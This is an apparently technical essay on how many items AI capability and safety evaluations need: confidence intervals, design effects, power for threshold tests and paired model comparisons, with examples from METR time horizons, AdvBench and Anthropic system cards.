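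Miller advises against removing attempt noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word. In a true/false test with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model would then always solve the items where x is above 0.5 and never solve the others. Attempt noise would disappear, but Var(x) would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving V as large as it was with a single attempt. The expected score can also change. If x were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it would rise from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator would be measuring a different quantity.

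### Items that come in groups

Suppose the team takes four vulnerabilities from each software project. A model that copes well with one part of a project will probably cope with the others, so the four results are not independent, and four vulnerabilities from four separate projects would be more informative. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sets out the standard correction. The variance grows by the *design effect*,

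1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the number of items per group and ρ, the *intra-class correlation*, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without accounting for groups of related questions. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM repeats each question in several languages. The design effect is the squared ratio of the standard error that accounts for groups to the one that doesn't.

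| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Growth in standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05-fold | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88-fold | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10-fold | about 2,900 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP provide about as much information as 1,000 independent questions, which is fewer than two per passage. RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives a more precise estimate. If the groups within each benchmark were equal in size, ρ would be about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. Because ρ varies this much, a planner should estimate it from a pilot or a similar benchmark rather than use a conventional value.

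For the vulnerability team, suppose that 20% of the variance in single-attempt results lies between projects. With four vulnerabilities per project, the design effect is 1.6, and an interval of ±5 points requires 616 vulnerabilities from 154 projects.

Grouping also reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. In Miller's illustration, four attempts per item cut the total variance from 0.25 to 0.125, but the variance between projects stays at 0.05. The between-project share therefore rises from 20% to 40%, and the design effect rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The team needs 424 vulnerabilities from 106 projects. Four attempts would have halved the number of items without grouping, but here they reduce it by less than a third.

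Adding items to existing groups soon stops narrowing the interval much. With single attempts and ρ = 0.2, a set of 20 projects can't have an effective sample size above 20/0.2 = 100, however many vulnerabilities the team finds in each, so the half-width can't fall below 9.8 points. A team that needs ±5 points has to find more projects.

### An uncertain success rate

The calculations so far use V = 0.25 for a single attempt, which is the worst case. An evaluator who expects a low success rate could plan with a smaller variance. At a rate of 10%, V is 0.09, and 385 independent items give a half-width of 3.0 points. But if the true rate turns out to be 30%, the same items give a half-width of 4.6 points. A half-width of 3 points would have required 897 items at a true rate of 30%, and 1,068 at 50%.

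The expected rate is easy to get wrong for a frontier model, because the obvious source is the previous model's score and the new model may be much better. To guard against this, the evaluator can plan with the plausible rate closest to 50%. If the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the evaluator should use 30%, which gives V = 0.21. The evaluator can also run a first batch of items, estimate V from it and then fix the total. The evaluator should write down the rule for the total before running the first batch and base it on the variance alone, so that nobody stops because the score looks good.

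A half-width that suits a rate of 50% may be useless for a rate near zero. An estimate of 4% ± 5 points barely distinguishes a model that almost never succeeds from one that succeeds one time in eleven. For low rates, setting the half-width as a fraction of the expected rate makes more sense. Estimating a 4% rate to within half its value, or ±2 points, requires 369 items, and the resulting interval still spans a threefold range, from 2% to 6%.

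### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few items and the success rate is near 0% or 100%, because the possible scores are far apart and cluster at that limit. The evaluator also has to calculate the standard error from the observed score, so when the success rate is high, a lucky run makes the estimate too high and the interval too narrow. For example, a model that solves 20 items out of 20 gets a score of 100% ± 0.

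If the model's true rate is 95%, it will solve all 20 items in about 36% of studies, and in each of those the interval will have zero width and miss the true rate. Across all possible scores, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, a percentage called the interval's *coverage*.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use normal-theory intervals with fewer than a few hundred items. To compare these intervals with the alternatives, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Normal-theory intervals fell well short of their stated confidence level in the smaller evaluations. In a direct calculation for the same set-up, the 95% normal-theory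 interval contains the true rate about 50% of the time with 3 items and 77% with 10.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results many times, also did badly. If a model solves every item, every resample has a perfect score, so the interval again has zero width.

Anglin found similar results for text classifiers, whose accuracy is also a success rate. When the rate was high and there were fewer than 50 observations, the normal-theory interval often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less. Even at rates between 50% and 70%, coverage in these small samples was often only about 92.5%.

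Both studies found methods that work much better. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that a test based on the observed score would not reject. It is similar to the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson intervals had close to the stated coverage at every sample size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all success rates as equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 83% to 100%.

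No method has exactly 95% coverage at every rate. With 20 items and a true rate of 95%, Wilson's coverage is 92% and Clopper-Pearson's is 98%. Wilson or Agresti-Coull is a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson suits an evaluator who has promised at least 95% coverage. The choice makes little difference when the sample is larger and the rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. For the score of 120 out of 200, Wilson gives 53.1% to 66.5% and the normal formula gives 53.2% to 66.8%.

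An evaluator who will report one of these intervals should also use it to plan the sample size. The table compares the normal formula with Anglin's figures for Agresti-Coull. By symmetry, the results for rates of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% also apply to rates of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

| Success rate | ±5 points, normal formula | ±5 points, Agresti-Coull | ±10 points, normal formula | ±10 points, Agresti-Coull |
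|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 323 | 320 | 81 | 78 |
| 80% | 246 | 245 | 62 | 61 |
| 90% | 139 | 145 | 35 | 40 |
| 95% | 73 | 93 | 19 | 31 |

The difference is trivial at 80% but substantial at 95%, where ±10 points takes 31 items and not 19.

Small sets are common in frontier evaluation, where items take experts a long time to write. Bowyer and colleagues list MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and a mathematics contest with 15 problems. Even a larger benchmark has few items per estimate if the evaluator reports each category separately. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues wrote, or an average of 13 per category. With 13 items and a rate of 50%, the normal formula gives a half-width of about 27 points. An evaluator who intends to report categories should first choose the interval width for each category, then add up the items needed.

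Evaluations with few groups need a further correction. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups of five and found that even the clustered standard errors Miller recommends gave poor coverage in small question sets. Of the methods they tried, only a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the variation between groups along with the overall rate, had the right coverage at all set sizes. They knew of no readily available conventional method for such data.

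Anglin has since tested a correction that uses the effective sample size in a Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval, then widens the interval with the t distribution, based on the number of groups. In a simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, the Agresti-Coull version had coverage of 94.7%, against 93.0% without the t correction. The intra-class correlation was about 0.1 in that simulation, but it averaged about 0.6 in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, close to the value that DROP's standard errors imply. Anglin's correction is easy to apply and looks sound for mild grouping, but these results don't establish that it works for groups as uniform as DROP's.

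### When more items would not narrow the interval

The width formula treats every additional item as equally informative, which is reasonable for a success rate but can be badly wrong for other measures of capability. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

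METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. At the same time, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Intervals for earlier models were wide too. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It said that intervals had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and that recent ones were wider because the suite was starting to run short of tasks hard enough for the models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from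 5 to 66 hours. He explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to estimate a horizon, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite.

The shorter tasks contribute little to the estimate of the 50% point. Suppose a model solves half of all 16-hour tasks and 80% of tasks a fifth as long. On the fitted curve, it would then solve about 95% of half-hour tasks and 99.5% of two-minute tasks. A task helps to locate the 50% point in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This quantity is largest when p is 0.5, as it is for the 16-hour tasks. A half-hour task therefore contributes less than a fifth as much as a 16-hour task, and a two-minute task about a fiftieth as much. Adding a hundred two-minute tasks would help about as much as adding two 16-hour tasks.

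Under the same assumptions, estimating the horizon to within a factor of two in each direction would take about 44 tasks near 16 hours long, even if METR already knew how steeply the curve falls. Eight-hour tasks would be nearly as informative, but only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond the longest tasks. Success on them is good evidence that a model's horizon is not much shorter than 8 hours, but weak evidence about whether it is 20 hours or 50. Setting an upper limit without relying on the assumed curve requires tasks that the model usually fails.

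An earlier expansion of METR's suite fits this account. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became significantly tighter.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. His estimates also predicted results better than METR's method did. METR obtains its intervals by resampling tasks and refitting the same kind of curve, so they do not include the error from choosing the wrong shape. Adding tasks would not remove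 that error unless METR also changed the curve.

In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The calculation above calls for longer tasks, but they introduce a different error. METR already estimates human time for some tasks that lack reliable timings, and timing experts on tasks that take days or weeks is expensive. If the estimated lengths are wrong, the horizon will be wrong too, even if the interval is narrow.

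### When an estimate needs power

Power matters for an estimate if people will compare it with a fixed value. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing. If a model's true rate is 30%, 323 items estimate it to within 5 points. But readers will first want to know whether the model does better than guessing, and 323 items give only about a 54% chance of showing that it does. For 80% power, the evaluator needs 610 items.

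The same problem arises when an evaluator publishes an estimate for each new release. If each estimate uses fresh items and has a half-width of 5 points, the change from one release to the next has a half-width of 7.1 points, and the evaluator has only a 28% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points. If readers will look at the changes more than at the levels, the evaluator should base the sample size on the precision needed for the changes.

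## Testing a model against a threshold

Some evaluations are run to settle a yes-or-no question. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete at least 20% of a class of hacking tasks. The important error rates are how often the evaluation would lead the developer to release a model above 20% without the safeguards, and how often it would lead the developer to impose them on a model well below 20%. The difference between completing 4% and 9% of the tasks doesn't matter here, because neither rate triggers the safeguards.

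### The burden of proof

An evaluator rejects a null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong. The null hypothesis can be that the model's rate is 20% or lower, in which case the evaluator looks for evidence of danger, or that the rate is 20% or higher, in which case the evaluator looks for evidence of safety. The two tests usually agree when there is plenty of data, but with little data the evaluator keeps whichever hypothesis they started from.

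If a model with a true rate of 30% is tested on 20 items against a threshold of 20%, the evaluator's starting presumption affects what the study can show. If the evaluator presumes the model is safe, the model has to solve at least 8 items to be significantly above the threshold at the 5% level, which happens in only 23% of such studies. In the other 77%, the evaluator reports that the model is "not significantly above the threshold". If the evaluator presumes the model is dangerous, the model has to fail all 20 items to be significantly below the threshold, which happens in fewer than one study in a thousand.

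A score that is "not significantly above" the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a small enough sample almost guarantees that result. With five items, a model has to solve four to be significantly above 20%, and even a model that solves half of all such tasks would do so only 19% of the time. A developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore do best to run as few items as possible. A score "significantly below" the threshold is strong evidence, and cutting the sample makes it harder to obtain. Presuming a model dangerous until it scores significantly below the threshold therefore gives a developer with a safe model a reason to run more items.

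Medical researchers assign the burden of proof this way when they test whether a cheaper or more convenient treatment is effective enough. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* (Turner, Clements and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of ODYSSEY, a trial of a new drug combination for children with HIV. The researchers expected treatment to fail in 18% of children in both groups. Their null hypothesis was that the new combination failed at least 10 percentage points more often, so they had to produce evidence that it did not. They needed 310 children per group for 90% power.

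When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. It applied its ASL-3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous, but had concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

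### Three verdicts from one interval

The evaluator can carry out the test with a confidence interval. A model is significantly below the threshold, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, when the upper end of its 90% interval is below the threshold. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test uses only the upper end, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. The Wilson interval matches the normal-approximation test, and the Clopper-Pearson interval matches the exact binomial test.

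The same interval can also show that a model is above the threshold, which gives a rule with three verdicts:

- *Below*, if the whole interval lies below the threshold.
- *Above*, if the whole interval lies above it.
- *Undetermined*, if the interval contains the threshold.

With 83 items and a 20% threshold, the exact version of this rule returns "below" if the model solves 10 or fewer items and "above" if it solves 24 or more. The table shows how often a model would get each verdict.

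| True rate | Below | Undetermined | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 37% | 63% |

The developer has to decide in advance what to do if the verdict is undetermined. If they release the model without extra safeguards, they are in effect presuming safety again, and 37% of models with a true rate of 30% would pass. If the burden of proof is on showing that the model is safe, the developer treats an undetermined model as above the threshold until there is better evidence.

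That evidence may come from more items, but the evaluator has to plan for a second test. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and the evaluator tests it at the 5% level, gets an undetermined result, doubles the number of items and tests the whole set again at 5%. The chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to about 8%. Testing at 2.5% each time keeps the total at or below 5%.

### How many items it takes to clear a model

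To clear a model is to conclude that its true rate is below the threshold. Call the threshold T and the true rate p. The evaluator clears the model if the observed rate is below

T − z_α√(T(1 − T)/n),

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The standard error in this line uses T because the test asks what would happen if the model were exactly at the threshold. The observed rate actually varies around p, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). For the evaluator to clear the model with probability 1 − β, the line has to lie z_β of these standard errors above p. Solving for n gives

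n = [(z_α√(T(1 − T)) + z_β√(p(1 − p)))/(T − p)]².

For a 20% threshold, 80% power and a true rate of 10%, this is

n = [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3)/0.10]² = 82.9,

or 83 items. If the true rate is 15%, the distance to the threshold is half as large and n rises to 368. For a true rate of 19% it is nearly 9,800. No affordable evaluation can clear a model that is just under the threshold, so the evaluator has to decide how far below it a model should be before failing to clear it would count as a serious mistake. That distance is the smallest effect of interest for this test.

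An evaluator who is unsure of the true rate can average the power over its plausible values. Turner and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of this for non-inferiority trials, and note that it usually requires more participants. If the evaluator thinks rates of 10% and 15% are equally likely, the chance of clearing the model with 83 items is 79% at the first rate and 28% at the second, an average of 54%. Raising the average to 80% takes about 226 items.

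The formula relies on the normal approximation, so its answer is worth checking with the exact binomial test. Power rises and falls in steps as the sample size changes because the number of solved items must be a whole number. At a true rate of 10%, exact power is 80.6% with 82 items but 79.5% with 83. In both cases the evaluator clears the model if it solves 10 or fewer items, and the larger set gives it one more chance to solve an eleventh.

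All these figures also assume independent trials. The design effect of 1.6 calculated earlier for vulnerabilities that share a project would raise 83 trials to 133. A threshold's wording can also leave it unclear what counts as a trial. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can write code to spread through a network and cause damage 10% of the time. That could mean one attempt in ten on a typical network, or nearly every attempt on one network in ten. The evaluator needs to decide which is meant before counting trials. If the trials are independent, showing that a model with a true rate of 5% is below that threshold would take 184 of them.

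### How a width target fails

An evaluator who plans for precision could easily get a much smaller sample size. If the expected rate is 10%, a half-width of 10 points looks sufficient, because the interval would extend only up to the 20% threshold. The width formula gives 1.96² × 0.09/0.10² = 34.6, or 35 items.

With 35 items, however, the evaluator can clear the model only if the observed rate is below 8.9%. By the normal approximation, a model with a true rate of 10% scores that low only about 41% of the time. Under the exact test, the model can solve at most 2 of the 35 items, which happens 31% of the time. Solving 3 would be too many, because a model at the threshold would solve 3 or fewer in 6% of studies. Although the evaluation achieved its planned precision, the developer would therefore impose unnecessary safeguards in more than two cases out of three.

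This is lower than the 50% power found earlier for a half-width equal to the effect. A one-sided test would normally increase power, but scores vary more at a true rate of 20% than at 10%, and the test has to allow for the larger variation. To reach 80% power, the evaluator would need a target width of ±6.5 points if the true rate is 10% and ±3.6 points if it is 15%. Those targets come from the power calculation, so the evaluator gains nothing by starting from width. Turner and colleagues find the same difficulty in clinical trials. An interval's width doesn't depend on what the trial is trying to show, and they conclude that choosing a sample size from precision alone would be difficult.

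A sample of 35 items is small, and it also has less power than a sample of 30. The evaluator clears the model at 2 or fewer with either sample, so adding five items reduces exact power by ten points, from 41% to 31%.

### Setting the error rates by their costs

When the evaluator presumes that a model is dangerous, a Type I error is a *missed danger*, meaning the evaluator clears a model that is at or above the threshold. A Type II error is a *false alarm*, meaning the evaluator fails to clear a safe model. Gekker and colleagues write that a missed danger can lead to a decision with serious consequences for safety, while an evaluation that is too strict restricts useful models and may lose credibility when a real danger appears.

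The usual error rates, 5% for Type I errors and 20% for Type II, treat a Type I error as more serious. If the evaluator presumes the model is dangerous, missed dangers are limited to 5%. If the evaluator presumes it is safe and keeps these rates, the 5% limit applies to false alarms instead, and a model at the level the test was designed to detect has a 20% chance of passing, which few developers would choose deliberately.

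The table gives the number of items for stricter limits on either error, with a 20% threshold.

| Chance of clearing a model at 20% | Chance of clearing a safe model | Items if the safe model is at 10% | Items if the safe model is at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 83 | 368 |
| 5% | 90% | 109 | 498 |
| 1% | 80% | 140 | 607 |
| 1% | 90% | 173 | 771 |

A rule from decision theory, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies to safety benchmarks, can convert the seriousness of each error into error rates. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous, multiplied by how many times more serious a missed danger is than a false alarm, are no greater than 1. If a missed danger is 100 times as serious and the odds are even before the evaluation, the result has to reduce the odds of danger at least 100-fold.

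In the 83-item design, the evaluator clears a model at 20% in 5% of studies and a model at 10% in 80%. Clearing a model therefore divides the odds that it is at 20% rather than 10% by 80/5 = 16, which is not enough. Keeping 80% power and cutting the chance of clearing a model at 20% to 0.8% raises the factor to 100 and takes 148 items. If the evaluator had started with odds of nine to one against danger, 83 items would be enough, because the factor needed would be only 11.

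A developer and a regulator are likely to disagree about those starting odds, and a developer confident in its model can use them to justify a very small evaluation. This is a good reason to write the two error rates into the policy before anyone tests the model. Gekker and colleagues similarly argue for agreeing on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in.

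### Power to compare and evidence to certify

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab, distinguishes the power to detect a difference between two models from the evidence needed to certify that one model's rate of harmful answers is acceptably low. Kaur argues that critics who consider only the first conclude too quickly that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

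AdvBench, one of the paper's main examples, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If one model answers 1% of such prompts harmfully and another 0.5%, a one-sided test on AdvBench has 22.6% power to detect the difference. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

The arithmetic is right. The two variances add to 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.014875/0.005² is about 3,679. For 520 prompts, the normal approximation gives 24% power. Kaur's 22.6% comes from 8,000 simulated comparisons and is slightly lower because the counts are so small. On average, the evaluator would compare five harmful answers with two or three.

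Certifying one model takes fewer prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving none on 299 prompts, and a 0.5% chance of giving none on all 520 in AdvBench. If a model gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, the odds that its rate is 0.5% rather than 1% would rise about 14-fold. Kaur concludes that a benchmark of this size is adequate for certifying a model against a 1% threshold.

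This is true of what a clean run would mean, but it leaves out how often a safe model would have one. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would answer all 520 prompts without a harmful response only 7% of the time. The one-sided 5% test allows one harmful answer, but this model would still pass only 27% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 1,990 prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the same test on AdvBench 90% of the time. So 520 prompts are enough to certify a model far below the limit, but too few for one at half the limit. Certification therefore needs a power calculation too, although a less demanding one than a comparison does.

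For rarer harms, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that a run with no harmful responses must include 915 prompts to shift the odds 100-fold from a harm rate of 1% towards half that rate. The same shift takes 9,204 prompts for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For 0.001% it would take more than 900,000, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

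These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for AdvBench because benchmark authors often write many variants of one request. Kaur gives an example with families of 25 prompts and an intra-class correlation of 0.1, which produce a design effect of 3.4. In a comparison, the 520 prompts would then give only as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the number required per model would rise from 3,679 to about 12,500.

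The design effect gives only a rough estimate of the chance of a clean run. Substituting the effective sample size of 153 for the actual 520 suggests that a model with a 1% rate would have a clean run 21% of the time. Kaur points out that a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own rate, is the better method. With the same inputs it gives about 8%, which is still 15 times the figure for independent prompts and above the 5% standard. Meeting that standard would take 25 such families, or 625 prompts, compared with 299 independent prompts. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed for illustration rather than measured on AdvBench, so the true correction could be smaller or larger.

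The comparison between models also treats their answers as independent, even though both models would normally be given the same prompts. When human experts probe a model, each prompt usually depends on the last reply. Kaur counts each such campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains.

In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the result against a 1% limit would be undetermined. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so these figures can't be used to test a limit on the share of harmful responses.

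Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions, applied equally to every benchmark because developers publish few measured rates. Two of the paper's eight benchmarks do not measure harmful answers. The benchmarks' prompts also differ markedly from a sample of 9,089 real user queries, so a low harm rate on AdvBench does not necessarily mean a low rate in ordinary use. Kaur also acknowledges that the sample provides little evidence about what deliberate attackers send.

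### Thresholds in two system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its safety evaluations of the model, applies a three-zone rule to two long virology tasks. In these tasks, a model has to plan how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. A score below 50% means the model does not need ASL-3 protections, a score above 80% means it does, and a score in between means it needs more evaluation.

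This resembles the three-verdict rule, but the middle zone covers models whose capability is itself borderline, and Anthropic compares the score with the boundaries without using an interval. A model that scored 49% on a handful of attempts would be ruled out, although its true performance could easily be above 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one task and 0.90 on the other, both reported as "max of 5", which presumably means the best of five attempts. Taking the best attempt is cautious because it makes a model harder to rule out, but the score then also depends on the number of attempts. The card's description of the tasks doesn't explain why five was chosen.

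For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely and two thought it was already possible. In the card, Anthropic nevertheless counts none of the 16 as believing the model could do this, presumably after later clarification. Anthropic says it set no rule-out threshold for the survey in advance, and it gives no statistical reason for asking 16 people. It also ran every automated autonomy evaluation 30 times without explaining that number, but the model scored too high on most of them for the results to help rule out the capability. Anthropic called the outcome a "gray zone". It did not apply the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, but it did prepare the sabotage risk report that its policy requires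 for models over the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, refers to "benchmarks of notable capability" where the earlier card had thresholds. The benchmark on the virology tasks is still 0.80, and the new model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The earlier model scored 0.79, just below the benchmark, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 means little unless readers know how much scores vary between attempts. Sample size matters less on a test of virology knowledge, because the model scored 58%, well above the benchmark of 22.1%, which is the experts' average.

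One of the biology tests asks the model to predict and design RNA sequences. The model passes the lower of two benchmarks if its average score over eight attempts exceeds the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. The card's description of the test does not explain the choice of eight attempts. Eight attempts give 80% power only if the model's true average is above the benchmark by about one standard deviation of its scores across attempts. The benchmark is also an estimate. If the 57 participants are a random sample of specialists, the 95% interval for the specialists' 75th percentile runs roughly from the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest participant score. Running the model eight more times would not narrow this interval.

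The September card also reports a test of how well the model can run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. More items of the same kind would not resolve the doubt about what the score means.

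Anthropic's most consequential finding in this card is that the model falls short of the threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. This finding rests mainly on expert judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, agrees with the conclusion but notes that it may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Two of the three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a score of zero. With so few experts and such wide disagreement, one more rating could change the overall result considerably.

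A larger panel would not be enough without a stated threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on the next card in the series, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Until a developer states that number, nobody can calculate how many experts or items the test needs, because the formula requires a value for T.

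## Comparing two models

Where no absolute threshold exists, a developer can still ask whether a new model is more capable than the last one, whose risks it has already assessed. This is a yes-or-no question, as in a threshold test, but it compares two uncertain scores instead of comparing one with a fixed value. The answer depends on the difference between the two success rates, so the evaluator should choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and plan for enough power to detect it.

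Choosing a sample size for the width of each model's own interval doesn't ensure that the study can detect a difference between the models. Suppose A's true rate is 70% and B's is 73%, and both attempt the same 897 items, enough to estimate A's rate to within 3 points. The two intervals will be separated by a gap only if the scores differ by about 6 points or more. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of items, that happens in about 3% of such studies, while a paired comparison of the same data is significant in 52%. The paired comparison does better because the two scores share part of their error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, notes that a test based only on the two standard errors doesn't account for this shared error.

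### Miller's paired formula

For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of items as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d²,

where d is the difference to detect, K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts each model makes per item, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' attempt noise. The other term is

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the two models' chances of solving a given item. The covariance is large when the models find the same items hard, and a larger covariance means fewer items. The second bracket is the V of the general formula, split into parts that the evaluator can estimate from earlier results.

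Miller's suggestion of 1,000 questions comes from an example in which each model's x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between them is 0.5, and there is no attempt noise. Each variance is then 1/12, and he correctly gives the covariance as 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24. He puts ω² at 1/9, and for a 3-point difference and 80% power he gets

n = 7.849 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969.

But 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 is 1/12, which gives

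n = 7.849 × (1/12)/0.03² ≈ 727.

The figure of 969 is correct for a variance of 1/9, but that variance would require a correlation of 1/3. No correction appears in the submission record for Miller's paper, which contains only the original version from November 2024.

This error makes the evaluation larger than necessary, which does little harm. The assumption of no attempt noise matters much more. The table keeps Miller's spread of x and the correlation of 0.5, but adds the attempt noise of 1/6 per model that pass/fail scoring would produce.

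| Attempts per item, each model | Items per model, separate sets | Items, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,361 | 3,634 |
| 4 | 2,181 | 1,454 |
| 10 | 1,745 | 1,018 |
| Unlimited | 1,454 | 727 |

If each model attempts each question once, the paired comparison needs five times as many questions as the version without noise, and 1,000 questions would give a minimum detectable effect of 5.7 points instead of 3. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by only a sixth, because it cancels the difficulty that the models share but not the noise in each model's attempts. This reduction rises towards a half as the evaluator adds attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied paired analysis to every pair in a large collection of models and likewise found that averaging several attempts raises power.

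### Pass/fail items and the disagreement rate

When each model attempts each pass/fail item once, the formula becomes simpler. The difference on an item is +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they get the same result. Let D be the *disagreement rate*, the share of items on which the results differ. The squared differences average D and the differences themselves average d, so V = D − d² and

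n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(D − d²)/d².

If the models with true rates of 70% and 73% attempt separate sets of items, V is 0.21 + 0.1971 = 0.4071, and 80% power requires about 3,550 items per model. If they attempt the same items and disagree on 20% of them, V is 0.1991 and about 1,736 items are enough. At 10% disagreement, about 864 are enough. The individual success rates do not appear in the paired formula and matter only because they limit how much the models can disagree. If the models' successes were independent, they would disagree on 40.8% of items, and the paired formula would give the same 3,550.

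Planning for a half-width of 3 points at 20% disagreement gives 850 items and 50% power to detect a true difference of 3 points. Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With 850 items, the observed difference has to exceed about 3 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 3 points, the significant results average 4.2. With 1,736 items, they average 3.4.

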